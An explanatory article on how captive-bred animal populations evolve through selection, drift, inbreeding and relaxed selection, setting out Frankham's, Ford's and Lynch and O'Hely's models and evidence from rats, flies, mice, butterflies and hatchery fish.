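# Genetic adaptation to captivity: how captive-bred populations evolve, and whether a preserved humanity would too

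## What is genetic adaptation to captivity?

Genetic adaptation to captivity is heritable change in a population caused by selection in a captive environment over generations. A zoo, hatchery, garden or laboratory feeds its animals or plants, protects them from predators and usually controls which of them breed. Some individuals survive and reproduce better under those conditions, and their offspring inherit some of the traits responsible, so the descendants of wild-caught animals gradually become better suited to captivity. Biologists worry about this mainly because many captive populations are meant to be returned to the wild. In the standard review, *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs*, Frankham (2008) expected it to have major effects on the success of reintroductions for species that have spent many generations in captivity, and thought it deserved far more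 attention than it was getting.

### Why wild species end up in captivity

Captive breeding, also called *ex situ* breeding, means breeding a species outside its natural habitat. Conservationists resort to it when the habitat no longer supports the species because people have cleared or polluted it, overhunted the species, or brought in new predators, competitors or diseases. Frankham counts 25 animal species that survived in captivity after dying out in the wild, including the Arabian oryx, the California condor, Przewalski's horse and 11 species of *Partula* snail. Other captive populations serve as insurance against the loss of a wild population, or supply young to reinforce a shrinking one.

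Far more species may need captive breeding than zoos have room for. Frankham cites estimates from the 1980s and 1990s that 2,000 to 3,000 species of land vertebrates may need it, and the decline of amphibians has since roughly doubled that number. According to a 1993 count, zoos and associated institutions had space for about 500 animal species.

Most programmes want to keep open the option of releasing their animals, as Frankham and Loebel (1992) noted in *Modeling problems in conservation genetics using captive Drosophila populations*. Adaptation to captivity puts that option at risk, so conservation programmes "aim to halt evolution", in the words of *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding* (2021), to keep the captive animals representative of their wild source. Adaptation is a problem only because of the plan to release the animals. It benefits a poultry farmer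 and, arguably, a zoo that never means to release anything, since animals that suit captivity breed better there.

### Selection, chance and upbringing

In biology, fitness is success in surviving and reproducing, and it depends on the environment. Breeders have made bulldogs, for example, so short and stout that they can hardly mate unaided. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals*, describe bulldogs as badly adapted to propagating themselves but still high in fitness, because people like them and help them reproduce. Without that help, the breed would probably vanish within a generation or two.

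Selection occurs when individuals with a trait leave more offspring than individuals without it. In captive flocks of the houbara bustard, a large ground-living bird that breeding centres rear for release, tamer birds may have such an advantage, according to *Reproductive performance in houbara bustard is affected by the combined effects* (2021). Nervous birds react as if the pen were more dangerous than it is, though the same caution could be useful elsewhere.

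Selection changes a trait in the next generation only to the extent that the trait is heritable. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences, which parents pass on predictably. If tameness depended wholly on how often a chick had met its keeper, its heritability would be zero, and breeding from the tamest birds would not make the next generation tamer. But tameness is at least partly heritable in red junglefowl, the wild form of the domestic chicken. Gering and colleagues describe experiments in which selection for tameness quickly shifted the birds' behaviour, growth and metabolism towards those of domestic hens. Some of that inheritance may be epigenetic, meaning that chemical marks on the DNA carry it without any change to the sequence.

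Captivity also weakens some selection pressures, such as predation and hunger, so variants that those pressures used to remove now persist. This is called relaxed selection. Captive mice are the usual example. Gering and colleagues report that the mice's responses to predators have become weaker and more variable than those of wild mice. Greater variation is expected when a pressure has gone and nothing has replaced it, because bold and timid mice then do equally well.

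Captive populations also change through genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of gene variants and is strongest in small populations. Zoos keep studbooks, which record each animal's ancestry. *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* (2015) reports that in the studbooks of captive mammals, one founder often leaves far more descendants than the others. That founder's gene variants, good and bad, became common by chance if it bred more because it arrived first or got on with its mate, but by selection if it bred more because it had inherited a placid temperament that suited zoo life. Nobody can tell which happened from the studbook alone.

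Inbreeding depression is lower fitness in the offspring of relatives. Much of it comes from recessive variants, which do harm only when an animal inherits two copies. Suppose one houbara in fifty carries a single copy of such a variant. If a male carrier mates with an unrelated female, she has a one in fifty chance of carrying it too. A quarter of the chicks of two carriers inherit two copies, so on average about 0.5 per cent of his chicks will be harmed. If he mates with his full sister, she has about a one in two chance of being a carrier, and the figure rises to roughly 12.5 per cent. Gering and colleagues note that in many domestic species inbreeding depression has reduced survival or made animals more prone to disease.

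Some differences between captive and wild animals come from plasticity, which is change in an individual's traits caused by its surroundings without any change in its genes. Houbara chicks that grow up without parents miss whatever the parents would have taught them, and *Conservation and Captive Breeding of the Asian Houbara Bustard (Chlamydotis macqueenii)* (2026) links this to poorer breeding after release. A better upbringing could in principle remove that deficit in one generation, but it would not remove inherited docility. Much of the research on captive-bred animals involves trying to separate genetic effects from the effects of upbringing and surroundings, because they look the same in a bird that fails to breed.

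### Four harmful changes, and how numbers affect them

Frankham distinguishes four harmful genetic changes in captivity: loss of genetic diversity, inbreeding depression, the build-up of new, mildly harmful mutations, and genetic adaptation to captivity. He links the first three to small population size, and captive populations are generally small. *Recovery of a nearly extinct Galápagos tortoise despite minimal genetic variation* (2012) explains that programmes for endangered species typically start with a few founders, and the cost of space then limits their growth.

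A captive population loses genetic diversity first because each generation inherits only a sample of the previous generation's gene copies, and that sample can miss rare variants. The expected loss per generation is 1/(2N<sub>e</sub>) of the remaining diversity. N<sub>e</sub>, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one. It is usually well below the headcount because a few animals do most of the breeding. A population with an N<sub>e</sub> of 50 loses 1 per cent of its remaining diversity each generation, while one with an N<sub>e</sub> of 500 loses 0.1 per cent.

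The same shortage leads to inbreeding. In a closed herd descended from a few founders, unrelated mates eventually run out, however carefully the keepers pair the animals.

Population size also affects harmful mutations, though less obviously. These mutations arise in every population, and selection removes them. But a mildly harmful mutation may reduce its bearer's offspring by only 1%, and in a small population, luck in who breeds outweighs an effect that small. At an N<sub>e</sub> of about 50, selection can barely act on such mutations, so their frequency drifts up about as easily as down, and some end up in every animal.

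By contrast, large, diverse populations adapt to captivity more than small, uniform ones, because adaptation requires genetic variation and selection is more effective when chance has less influence. Williams and Hoffman (2009), in *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs*, expect adaptation to increase with effective population size, genetic diversity, the strength of selection and the number of generations in captivity. According to Frankham, the adaptation comes mainly from rare, partly recessive alleles (versions of a gene) that were harmful in the wild. Selection there never quite eliminated them because single copies did little damage. In captivity, these alleles are useful and spread. A very small group of founders may lack them, which helps explain why small populations adapt less.

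The standard protection against the other three changes is a large, genetically diverse population, but such a population also has the most scope to adapt to captivity. When Frankham wrote, the recommended management regimes addressed those three changes, directly or indirectly, but not adaptation itself.

The division is less clear than the list suggests. *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* (2026) lists relaxed selection on harmful variants as a separate problem, and relaxed selection does not depend on a small population. A mutation that weakens an animal's night vision does no harm in a lit aviary, so it could slowly build up even in a captive flock of ten thousand.

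The causes are hard to separate in practice, as in the Mallorcan midwife toad, whose tadpoles develop defences when predators are present. *Evolutionary principles guiding amphibian conservation* (2020) reports that more than eight generations in captivity reduced both this response and the toads' genetic variation. Williams and Hoffman cite the case as genetic adaptation to captivity, and they may be right. If defences take energy to build, tadpoles that build less of them should do better in a safe tank. But the response could also have weakened through drift in a small colony, or through relaxed selection, without any advantage to tadpoles with weaker defences.

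### Keepers, cages and domestication

Selection can occur in captivity even when keepers are not trying to change the animals. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a chosen standard, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value most without intending to alter the breed. He treated natural selection on domestic animals as a separate process that sometimes worked against the breeder. Later writers have used his terms more loosely. Gering and colleagues, for instance, apply "unconscious" to any trait that evolves unintentionally while people breed animals in unnatural surroundings, which includes the effects of natural selection in captivity as well as those of the keeper's habits.

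Selection in captivity can be deliberate, an unintended result of handling, or natural. Researchers who deliberately bred captive foxes only for tameness changed the animals' bodies and physiology as well as their behaviour. Another group often handled wild mice in a semi-captive colony without trying to breed them for any trait. Within ten years the mice had patches of white fur and shorter heads, which Gering and colleagues attribute to indirect selection for tameness. Natural selection continues even where staff have no preferences and keep their distance, because food, crowding, disease and shelter differ from those in the wild. The comparison below condenses one by Gering and colleagues between wild and domestic environments. Zoos and hatcheries share many of the domestic conditions, but not all of them.

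| Source of selection | In the wild | Under domestication | Traits it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mating | Competition and choice among many partners | Little or no competition; pedigrees or artificial insemination often decide | Sexual traits, behaviour, reproductive biology |
| Social life | Lower density, shifting groups, self-chosen territories | Higher density; people set groups, ages and territories | Aggression, parental care, cognition |
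| Diet | Variable, dependent on the place | Plentiful, uniform and rich | Digestion, metabolism, foraging |
| Enemies | Predators, competitors, many sources of infection | Protection and medicine, but local outbreaks in uniform groups | Immunity, behaviour |
| Physical surroundings | Varied and fluctuating | Stable | Body form, physiology, behaviour |

In the text of *On the Origin of Species* reproduced by Darwin Online, Darwin remarked that hardly any young animal is harder to tame than a wild rabbit and scarcely any is tamer than a domestic one. He doubted that people had often selected rabbits for tameness alone, so he attributed the inherited change chiefly to "habit and long-continued close confinement". That explanation assumed that offspring could inherit their parents' habits, which biologists no longer accept as a general mechanism. By 1868, according to Frankham, Darwin was arguing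 that natural selection for tameness and other adaptations to captivity was inevitable, especially in domestication. Such selection doesn't require breeders to prefer calm rabbits, because a doe too frightened to feed or nurse properly in a hutch raises fewer young.

Domestication combines all of these processes, usually over a long time and with people in control of breeding. Taming changes only the individual, so the cubs of a tame, hand-reared cheetah would be born as wild as any others. The line between adaptation to captivity and domestication depends partly on definitions. Frankham attributes the adaptation to natural selection, while Williams and Hoffman include artificial selection as well. *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* treats genetic adaptation to an artificial environment, under human selection criteria, as synonymous with domestication, so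 a zoo can domesticate a species without meaning to. That seems right about the mechanism, though calling every zoo tiger a domestic animal would be a stretch. A conservation programme can refuse to breed for particular traits, and it can choose pairs by pedigree so that the keepers' favourites gain no advantage. It has much less control over natural selection, because it cannot reproduce the wild in an enclosure.

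Frankham calls the traits that captivity favours "overwhelmingly disadvantageous" in nature, and cites evidence from turkeys, amphibians, plants, insects and above all fish. But dogs, cats and pigs have escaped from domestication and thrive over much of the world, which is some evidence against the idea that captivity ruins animals permanently. Gering and colleagues also complain that researchers have rarely measured the fitness of domesticated animals outside captivity, except in fish. Feral animals are less reassuring evidence for endangered species, because the feral populations that people notice are the ones that succeeded, often after many escapes, and a recovery programme may have only a few dozen animals to release.

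How much a population adapts to captivity depends on how many generations it spends there. Frankham cites a 1986 estimate by Soulé and colleagues that many species may face 100 to 200 years in captivity, since suitable habitat will become available only after the human population has fallen. In that time, a small rodent that breeds every year would pass through 100 to 200 generations, a species with a ten-year generation through 10 to 20, and a tortoise with a 25-year generation through four to eight. The midwife toads had lost part of their defences after nine to twelve generations. *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding* reports genetic change in steelhead trout after a single generation.

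## How fast does theory say a captive population should change?

How quickly a captive population adapts depends mainly on how strongly captivity selects on a trait and on how much of the trait parents pass on, which is its heritability (h²). Animal and plant breeders combine the two in the breeder's equation, R = h²S. R, the response to selection, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the average of the animals that become parents minus the average of the whole population.

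Suppose four houbara hens bolt when a keeper comes within 10, 15, 25 and 30 metres, an average of 20. The tamest hen raises four chicks, the next three, the next two, and the most nervous hen raises one. Counting each hen once for every chick gives an average of 16.5 metres, so S is −3.5 metres. If the heritability is 0.2 and the cocks show the same pattern, R is 0.2 × −3.5 = −0.7 metres. Once the chicks have grown up in the same pens, they will bolt at 19.3 metres on average.

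All four hens bred, so a plain average of the parents would still be 20 metres and would hide the selection. For this reason, *Predicted Fitness Effects of Interbreeding between Hatchery and Natural Populations* counts each parent in proportion to its number of offspring. The paper is by the Hatchery Scientific Review Group (HSRG), which advises on salmon hatcheries in the Pacific Northwest. The chicks inherit only a fifth of their parents' difference because the rest came from the parents' own experience, or from combinations of genes that break up when eggs and sperm form. In salmon and trout, according to HSRG, most traits related to survival or fitness have heritabilities below 0.5.

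### Adding up the generations

Frankham uses the breeder's equation to predict the total change over many generations:

GA(t) ≈ S h² Σ (1 − 1/(2N<sub>e</sub>))<sup>i−1</sup>, summed over generations i = 1 to t

GA(t) is the cumulative genetic change in reproductive fitness after t generations in captivity, measured in the units of the trait, such as surviving offspring per pair. S h² is the response in the first generation. The bracket is the share of genetic diversity that remains after one generation of drift, so the response gets a little smaller each generation. In *Genetics and extinction*, Frankham (2005) uses the same bracket to calculate how much heterozygosity, a standard measure of diversity, a closed population keeps.

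With an N<sub>e</sub> of 50, the bracketed term is 0.99. If the first generation's response is 1, the second generation adds 0.99, the third 0.98 and the hundredth only 0.37. With an N<sub>e</sub> of 500, the term is 0.999 and the hundredth generation still adds 0.91.

| N<sub>e</sub> | Total after 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 43.4 | 50 |
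| 50 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 48.8 | 95.2 | 1,000 |

The upper limit on the total response to selection is 2N<sub>e</sub> times the response in the first generation. A population reaches half of that limit in roughly 1.4N<sub>e</sub> generations, or about 69 generations at an N<sub>e</sub> of 50.

These totals show that keeping diversity can conflict sharply with limiting adaptation. After 100 generations the larger population has kept 90 per cent of its original diversity and the smaller one only 37 per cent, but the larger one has also adapted to captivity 50 per cent more. *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* reports that, among fruit flies kept for 50 generations, only some of the large populations became fitter in captivity, while inbreeding made the small ones less fit.

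The extra adaptation in a larger population depends on how fast the species breeds. Over ten generations, total adaptation differs by only about 4 per cent between an N<sub>e</sub> of 50 and one of 500. A zoo antelope with a ten-year generation would take a century to get that far, so a larger herd would add almost no adaptation in that time. The conflict matters much more for a mouse or a fly. The relevant population size is N<sub>e</sub>, which can be far smaller than the headcount. *Rapid loss of genetic variation in large captive populations* estimates an N<sub>e</sub> of only 185 to 253 for fruit fly populations of about 5,000.

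At t = 1 the sum is 1 for every population, so N<sub>e</sub> should make no difference to the first generation's response. Fraser, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Population correlates of rapid captive‐induced maladaptation in a wild fish*, bred more than 600 families from nine wild brook trout populations and reared them for one generation in a common hatchery. Lifetime success in captivity varied fourteenfold among the populations. Populations with lower heterozygosity did worse, but N<sub>e</sub> explained little or none of the variation. This fits the equation only loosely, because the researchers measured how well the fish coped with captivity, not how far they had evolved.

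### What the equation leaves out

Frankham's sum holds S constant, so selection would have to be as strong in generation 100 as in generation 1. That seems unlikely once most animals breed well in captivity. In one experiment, fruit flies doubled their captive fitness in eight generations. But when Gilligan and Frankham followed large populations for more than 80 generations in *Dynamics of genetic adaptation to captivity*, captive fitness only about tripled. With constant selection and a large N<sub>e</sub>, the gain after 80 generations should have been nearly ten times the gain after eight.

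The sum also ignores immigration and new mutations. Williams and Hoffman point out that wild animals joining the captive population slow its adaptation, and that even limited migration keeps two populations genetically similar. New mutations would restore some of the diversity that drift removes, but over a few dozen generations this matters less than it might seem, because a population taken from the wild starts with a large stock of old mutations.

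The size of that stock depends on the balance between mutation, which keeps creating harmful variants, and selection, which keeps removing them. In *Captive breeding and the genetic fitness of natural populations*, Lynch and O'Hely (2001) put the frequency at which the two cancel out at about u/s, where u is the rate at which mutation creates the variant and s is the loss of fitness per copy. If u is one in 100,000 and s is 1 per cent, about one gene copy in a thousand is the harmful version. Harmful variants are therefore rare at any one gene, but animals have thousands of genes. Adding these up, Lynch and O'Hely put the average number of harmful mutations per individual at U/s, where U is the total number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation. If U is 1 and s is 2.5 per cent, each animal carries about 40, as many as would arise in 40 generations.

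### Rare variants and the cost of adapting

Frankham's case that adaptation comes mainly from rare, partly recessive variants rests on this stock. In a population that has lived in one habitat for a long time, the variants that work well there are already common, so most of the remaining variation in fitness comes from harmful ones. When a variant has a frequency of 1 per cent, 99 per cent of its copies are paired with a normal version of the gene, where selection against them is weak. If captivity makes such a variant beneficial, selection can favour it from the first generation.

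That argument also explains why a gain in one environment is so often a loss in the other. The captive population becomes fitter in captivity by accumulating gene variants that selection had been removing in the wild. There must be exceptions, such as a variant that was rare only because it was new, and those gains would not reduce fitness after release.

The evidence comes from several directions:

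- In captive olive fruit flies, one version of an enzyme gene rose from a frequency of 1 per cent to about 40 per cent.
- In captive screwworm flies, a rare variant with lower enzyme activity became more common, and it impaired the flies' flight.
- Hatchery fish carry elevated frequencies of null alleles, versions of genes that produce no working enzyme and are rare in wild fish. Drift in small hatcheries could also have done this, so it is weaker evidence.

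Frankham also relies on crosses between fruit fly populations kept apart in captivity for 45 to 50 generations. The crossed offspring did worse than their parents in captive conditions, presumably because each population had adapted through partly different sets of rare variants and crossing broke up those sets. But they did better than their parents in simulated wild conditions, as expected if the variants were recessive and harmful there, since the copies inherited from one population could mask harmful variants from the other. Crossing populations that were merely inbred could produce a similar gain, but with an N<sub>e</sub> of 500 the inbreeding coefficient would reach only about 4 per cent in 45 generations.

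When selection rapidly spreads a rare variant, neighbouring stretches of DNA spread with it, and diversity there falls faster than drift alone would cause. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. Montgomery, Woodworth and colleagues (2010) found signs of selection at all eight marker sites they examined in captive fruit flies (*Widespread selective sweeps affecting microsatellites in Drosophila populations adapting to captivity*). The markers don't affect fitness, so selection must have been acting on genes near every one of them, which suggests that a great many genes were involved.

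If rare variants supply most of the response, Frankham's formula probably understates how much population size matters at the start, because it gives large and small populations the same first response. A variant at 1 per cent in the wild has an 18 per cent chance of being among the 20 gene copies that ten founders carry, against 87 per cent for a hundred founders. The formula also assumes that diversity only falls. At a single gene, the variation that selection can use is greatest when both versions are common, so it rose about 24-fold as the olive fly variant went from 1 to 40 per cent, assuming that the variant's effect stayed the same. Response at such genes would speed up before it slowed down. Frankham notes that there is little evidence on how recessive these variants are in captivity, and a variant that was beneficial there only in two copies would spread very slowly at first.

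### Ford's model: two environments, two optima

The equation above describes a closed captive population. Many hatcheries release fish that breed with wild ones, and Ford's 2002 model covers this case. HSRG adopted it for its assessments because it is relatively simple and rests on well-established quantitative genetics.

Ford considers a single trait with one best value in the wild and another in captivity. The further an animal's value is from the local optimum, the lower its fitness, along a bell-shaped curve. He assumes that populations are large enough to ignore drift, that animals mate at random, and that neither heritability nor population size declines as selection proceeds. The selection differential in each environment is then

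S = (θ − P) × σ²/(ω² + σ²)

where θ is the optimum, P the population's current average, σ² the variance of the trait and ω² the width of the fitness curve (a narrow curve means strong selection). Multiplying by h² gives the response, as before. Unlike Frankham's S, this one shrinks as the population approaches its optimum.

Withler, Bradford and colleagues (2018), in *Genetically Based Targets for Enhanced Contributions to Canadian Pacific Chinook Salmon Populations*, used a model of this type with an optimum of 100 in the river and 80 in the hatchery, a variance of 10 and a heritability of 0.25. For strong selection they set ω² at 100. A closed hatchery population that starts at 100 then has a selection differential S of −20 × 10/110, or about −1.8, and a response of about −0.45, so the next generation averages about 99.5. Each generation closes about 2.3 per cent of the remaining gap, and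 the population takes about 30 generations to get halfway to the hatchery optimum. With weak selection (ω² = 1,000), it takes about 280.

Now suppose that hatchery-origin fish supply a tenth of the parents in the river every generation, and that the hatchery never takes in wild fish. After ten generations the river population has slipped only to 98.6 and lost less than 1 per cent of its fitness. The loss reaches about 7 per cent after 20 generations and 36 per cent after 50. The population settles at about 83.8, with a fitness loss of roughly 70 per cent. Natural selection in the river corrects only 2.3 per cent of the gap per generation, too little to offset a 10 per cent inflow from an increasingly domesticated hatchery.

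If wild fish make up half the hatchery's parents and everything else stays the same, the river population does much better, settling at about 96.8 and losing roughly 5 per cent of its fitness. The outcome depends mostly on the balance between gene flow from hatchery to river and gene flow from river to hatchery. HSRG says the true genetic contributions are very hard to estimate, so it instead uses the proportion of hatchery-origin fish among river spawners (pHOS) and the proportion of natural-origin fish in the broodstock (pNOB).

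These losses depend heavily on how far apart the two optima are. A gap of 20 is more than six standard deviations of the trait, whereas HSRG's illustrations use gaps of one to three. With a gap of three standard deviations and equally strong selection, even a population that had reached the hatchery optimum would keep about two-thirds of its wild fitness. But selection acts on many traits in fish at once, and the losses multiply. With the wider gap, ten generations in a closed hatchery reduce wild fitness by about 7 per cent through one trait, and would reduce it by more than half through ten independent traits of the same kind.

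With these settings, selection on one trait would reduce fitness in the wild by about 0.1 per cent in a single generation of hatchery breeding. If hatchery fish do lose a large part of their fitness that quickly for genetic reasons, selection must be much stronger than assumed here or act on many more traits.

The populations in Ford's model also cannot die out, as real ones can. Falcy presented simulations of individual fish in which the hatchery "mined" the wild population for broodstock until none were left. He reasonably concluded that the two kinds of model can give different results. The simulation was more realistic, but choosing its parameter values was still a problem.

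### Lynch and O'Hely's model: harmful mutations in a sheltered population

Lynch and O'Hely model harmful mutations instead of a trait with an optimum. In their basic model, every mutation is harmful in the wild and less harmful or harmless in captivity. When captive and wild animals interbreed, a gene's descendants spend some generations in each place, and selection acts at full strength against a harmful variant only during the generations in the wild.

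Let w be the share of generations that a gene spends in the wild. If captivity removes selection completely, the average number of harmful mutations per animal rises from U/s to U/(ws). The resulting extra loss of fitness, which Lynch and O'Hely call the supplementation load, is

L = 1 − e<sup>−U(1−w)/w</sup>

The harm per mutation, s, cancels out because milder mutations become proportionally more common. This is useful because s is hard to measure.

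With U at 1, which Lynch and O'Hely consider likely for vertebrates, equal exchange between captivity and the wild (w = ½) lowers the wild population's fitness by 63 per cent. If all captive parents are wild-born each generation, but half of the wild population's parents still come from captivity, w rises to two-thirds and the load falls to 39 per cent. Even the best broodstock policy therefore leaves a substantial load, because selection against mutations is still regularly relaxed. If captivity keeps half the strength of natural selection, the load is roughly half as large.

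The worst case is a captive population that takes in no wild animals and experiences no selection. It accumulates harmful mutations without limit, and even a small flow of its offspring into the wild eventually drives wild fitness to zero. No real hatchery or zoo removes all selection, but moderate selection in captivity barely improves the outcome. When the whole wild population comes from a closed captive one, and selection there is 40 per cent as strong as in the wild, the eventual load is 78 per cent.

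The wild population approaches its final load sooner in Lynch and O'Hely's model than in Ford's, typically reaching half of it in 10 to 20 generations and 90 per cent in about four times as long. In their example, each adult in a sparse wild population could produce four adult offspring, and a stable population needs two, so a load above 50 per cent leaves the population unable to replace itself. This can go unnoticed while supplementation continues, because captive-bred animals make up the shortfall.

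Captivity actively favours some variants that are harmful in the wild. Lynch and O'Hely suggest that these may include variants that remove energy-intensive behaviour for finding food or avoiding predators, since animals in a tank save energy without it. Whether such a variant takes over depends on its advantage in captivity relative to its disadvantage in the wild, and on how much time genes spend in each environment. If they spend half their generations in each, an advantage moderately larger than the disadvantage is enough. If this happens at 25 genes, and each variant cuts wild fitness by 2 per cent per copy, wild fitness falls by 63 per cent. Stopping the releases will not restore it, because the wild versions of those genes have gone.

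The two models therefore differ about recovery. In Ford's model, heritability never runs out, so a wild population that stops receiving hatchery fish moves back towards its old optimum, though with the values above it would close only half the gap every 30 generations. Lynch and O'Hely expect recovery in several dozen generations if the harmful variants are common but have not completely replaced the wild ones. If they have, recovery needs new mutations or wild animals from elsewhere. A small population can also lose the wild variants by drift. Lynch and O'Hely estimate that drift alone could reduce fitness by more than 0.5 per cent per generation if the combined captive and wild population has an N<sub>e</sub> of a few hundred or less.

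They call their results "remarkably consistent" with Ford's and take this as a sign that damage generally results when selection differs between two environments. The agreement is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one way of describing genes. The size of the damage is less certain, because in both cases it depends on quantities that few people have measured. Lynch and O'Hely put U between 0.1 and 1. At 0.1, equal exchange would reduce fitness by about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at 1.

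They also doubt that a large captive population, which has more rare variants, is safer for the wild one. And they find a drawback to a standard zoo practice. Many programmes try to give every pair the same number of surviving young, partly to slow adaptation. *Does equalization of family sizes reduce genetic adaptation to captivity?* reports that this roughly halves the rate of adaptation in fruit flies. But it also removes selection between families against harmful mutations, so the mutations build up faster.

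### A test of relaxed selection in houseflies

Relaxed selection is harder to demonstrate than adaptation, because inbreeding and drift can produce the same decline. One housefly experiment got around this by killing every fly at 21 days. This removed selection against genes that did harm only after that age, while selection on early life continued. The experimenters kept some populations at an N<sub>e</sub> of at least 500 and others at 50 for 24 generations.

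In the first 21 days of life, egg-laying and the number of offspring fell by 1.5 per cent per generation in the small populations and by less than 0.2 per cent in the large ones, which is the usual effect of inbreeding. After day 21 the large populations lost as much as the small ones, about 1.7 per cent per generation. At that rate a population loses about a third of its late-life reproduction in 24 generations. Theory predicts equal losses for mutations that have become neutral, because a large population produces more of them but each is proportionally less likely to spread to every animal.

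Late reproduction could also have declined because ending life at 21 days favors variants that increase early egg-laying at the expense of later egg-laying. But selection for such variants should have been more effective in the large populations, and these did not decline faster.

The result is evidence against the idea that a large enough population is safe. The comparison with a zoo is only partial, because the experiment completely removed selection from one part of life, while captive animals still have to hatch or be born, feed, resist infection and raise young. Still, the decline happened in a part of life that the flies no longer reached, so a keeper who counted only the offspring born in the cages would have missed it.

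## What happened in laboratory and long-kept captive stocks?

The housefly experiment, like most experiments on captive stocks, counted offspring only in the laboratory. Researchers have therefore learned a good deal about how animals get better at living in captivity, but much less about how those animals would do outside it.

### Breeding better in captivity

The classic early case is a colony of wild Norway rats that Helen Dean King kept for 14 years and described in 1939. Frankham reports that after 25 generations the rats first bred 55 per cent earlier than at the start, stayed fertile more than twice as long and had almost three times as many litters. The share of sterile females fell from 35 per cent to zero. The rats also became more docile and much better mothers.

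Some of this change was recovery. Newly caged wild rats breed badly, with litters of about six young instead of the usual ten or so in the wild, and King's rats took about 20 generations to regain normal litter sizes. Her later rats may have been less disturbed by cages without being any more fertile than their ancestors had been in the wild. The figures also compare later generations of one colony with earlier ones, so better feeding or handling could explain part of the change. But when a third of the females leave no young, any inherited trait that helps females breed will spread quickly.

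Fruit flies allow a better comparison. Frankham and Loebel kept a large population in captivity for a year, about eight generations, and then compared it with flies newly caught from the same source. They used a competitive index, which measures how many offspring a group leaves when it competes with a standard strain. The captive flies scored twice as high. Because the two groups shared a source, local differences between populations are unlikely to explain the result.

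Gilligan and Frankham then followed large populations for up to 87 generations and found that fitness in captivity rose to 3.33 times its starting level. A quarter of the total gain came within 6 generations, half within 15, three-quarters within 31 and 95 per cent within 67. On that curve, the first generation added about 10 per cent of starting fitness and the sixtieth less than 1 per cent.

Loss of diversity through drift can hardly explain why the curve flattened so early. In Frankham's formula, a population gets halfway to its limit in about 1.4N<sub>e</sub> generations, so a halfway point at 15 generations would require an N<sub>e</sub> of only about 11. With the N<sub>e</sub> that Briscoe, Malpica and colleagues estimated in *Rapid loss of genetic variation in large captive populations of Drosophila Flies*, drift would take about 260 to 350 generations to halve the variation. More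 likely, the flies were approaching the best form for laboratory life, as in Ford's model, or the most useful variants had already spread.

Chance also poorly explains the kinds of change researchers see. According to *Genomic signatures of domestication on neurogenetic genes in Drosophila melanogaster*, strains that evolved separately under similar laboratory conditions have come to resemble each other in early egg-laying, development and how soon females mate again. Drift would have made them diverge.

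Mammals can change quickly too. Lacy, Alaks and Walsh (2013), in *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, started six populations of white-footed mice from the same ten wild-caught pairs and bred them for 18 generations. Each pair had 70 days to produce a first litter and could raise at most two litters. Over the generations, a much larger share of pairs bred, and they conceived sooner. The schedule could have caused this, because pairs that took longer than 70 days left no descendants.

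As the mice came to breed faster, their litter size, pup survival and weight at weaning slowly declined, by about as much as expected from inbreeding. To test whether inbreeding was the cause, Lacy and colleagues crossed separate populations in the last two generations. These traits recovered, but the mice still bred faster. This is good evidence that inbreeding caused the decline and that the faster breeding was an adaptation.

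The mice also show that keepers can badly misjudge which traits suit an animal to captivity. Many caged mice do repeated back-flips off the cage roof, and Lacy and colleagues suspected this was a sign of poor adaptation. In two of the six populations, they bred only from the mice that flipped and gnawed at the bars least. Reproduction fell sharply, and one of the two populations died out at the ninth generation. In the populations where they did not select against flipping, it increased greatly, and the mice that flipped more also reproduced better.

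A stock of large white butterflies went through far more generations, between 100 and 150. It had been in captivity for more than 25 years, according to *Adaptations to captivity in the butterfly Pieris brassicae (L.)*, an entry in Conservation Evidence's database of study summaries. In 2001 Lewis and Thomas reported that the captive butterflies were heavier than recently wild ones reared in the same conditions, with smaller and stubbier wings. The captive females also laid far more eggs, about 13 times as many by Frankham's account.

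That figure probably overstates the change in how many eggs the females could produce, because Lewis and Thomas counted eggs in cages, where a wild female may lay fewer than she would in a cabbage field. But the captive females also had heavier ovaries at the peak of laying, so their bodies had changed as well as their behaviour. Insects built for strong flight generally lay fewer eggs or lay them later, and a caged butterfly has little use for strong flight. Lewis and Thomas did not measure how well the captive stock would survive outdoors. They had only one captive stock, so chance could have contributed to its wing shape.

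### The cost under wild-like conditions

For *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations*, Woodworth and three colleagues kept 23 fruit fly populations for 50 generations at five sizes, from an N<sub>e</sub> of 25 (eight populations) to 500 (two populations). They measured fitness both in captivity and in conditions meant to imitate the wild. However well they did in captivity, all 23 populations did much worse than control flies in the "wild" conditions, with fitness losses of 64 to 86 per cent.

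The largest and smallest populations lost the most fitness. Genetic analyses suggested that inbreeding depression and adaptation to captivity were the causes, and the importance of each probably depended on population size. After 50 generations, the expected inbreeding coefficient (the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy) is about 64 per cent at an N<sub>e</sub> of 25 but only 5 per cent at 500. Inbreeding of 5 per cent could not plausibly remove two-thirds of a population's fitness, so adaptation probably caused most of the loss in the large populations. However, there were only two populations at the largest size, so the evidence that they did worse than the medium-sized ones is weak.

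Some of the large populations had improved only modestly in their bottles but had lost most of their ability to reproduce elsewhere.

The "wild" conditions were still a laboratory imitation, but insects released for practical purposes give some evidence from real fields. Biological control programmes breed insects and release them against pests. Frankham cites a 1980 finding by Myers and Sabath that these programmes did worse the longer the insects had been in captivity. Long-kept stocks may also be more inbred, so adaptation need not be the only reason. *Climate stress resistance in male Queensland fruit fly varies among populations* reports that the flies mated at a younger age after only four generations in captivity and later laid more eggs, but that domesticated flies spread less widely after release.

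### Defences that nothing maintains

Captive animals may lose an ability because it reduces their survival or reproduction, as the butterflies' wings perhaps did, or because relaxed selection lets it decay. In the first case, the ability should decline across the whole population, often quickly. Decay should be slower and leave more variation in performance between individuals.

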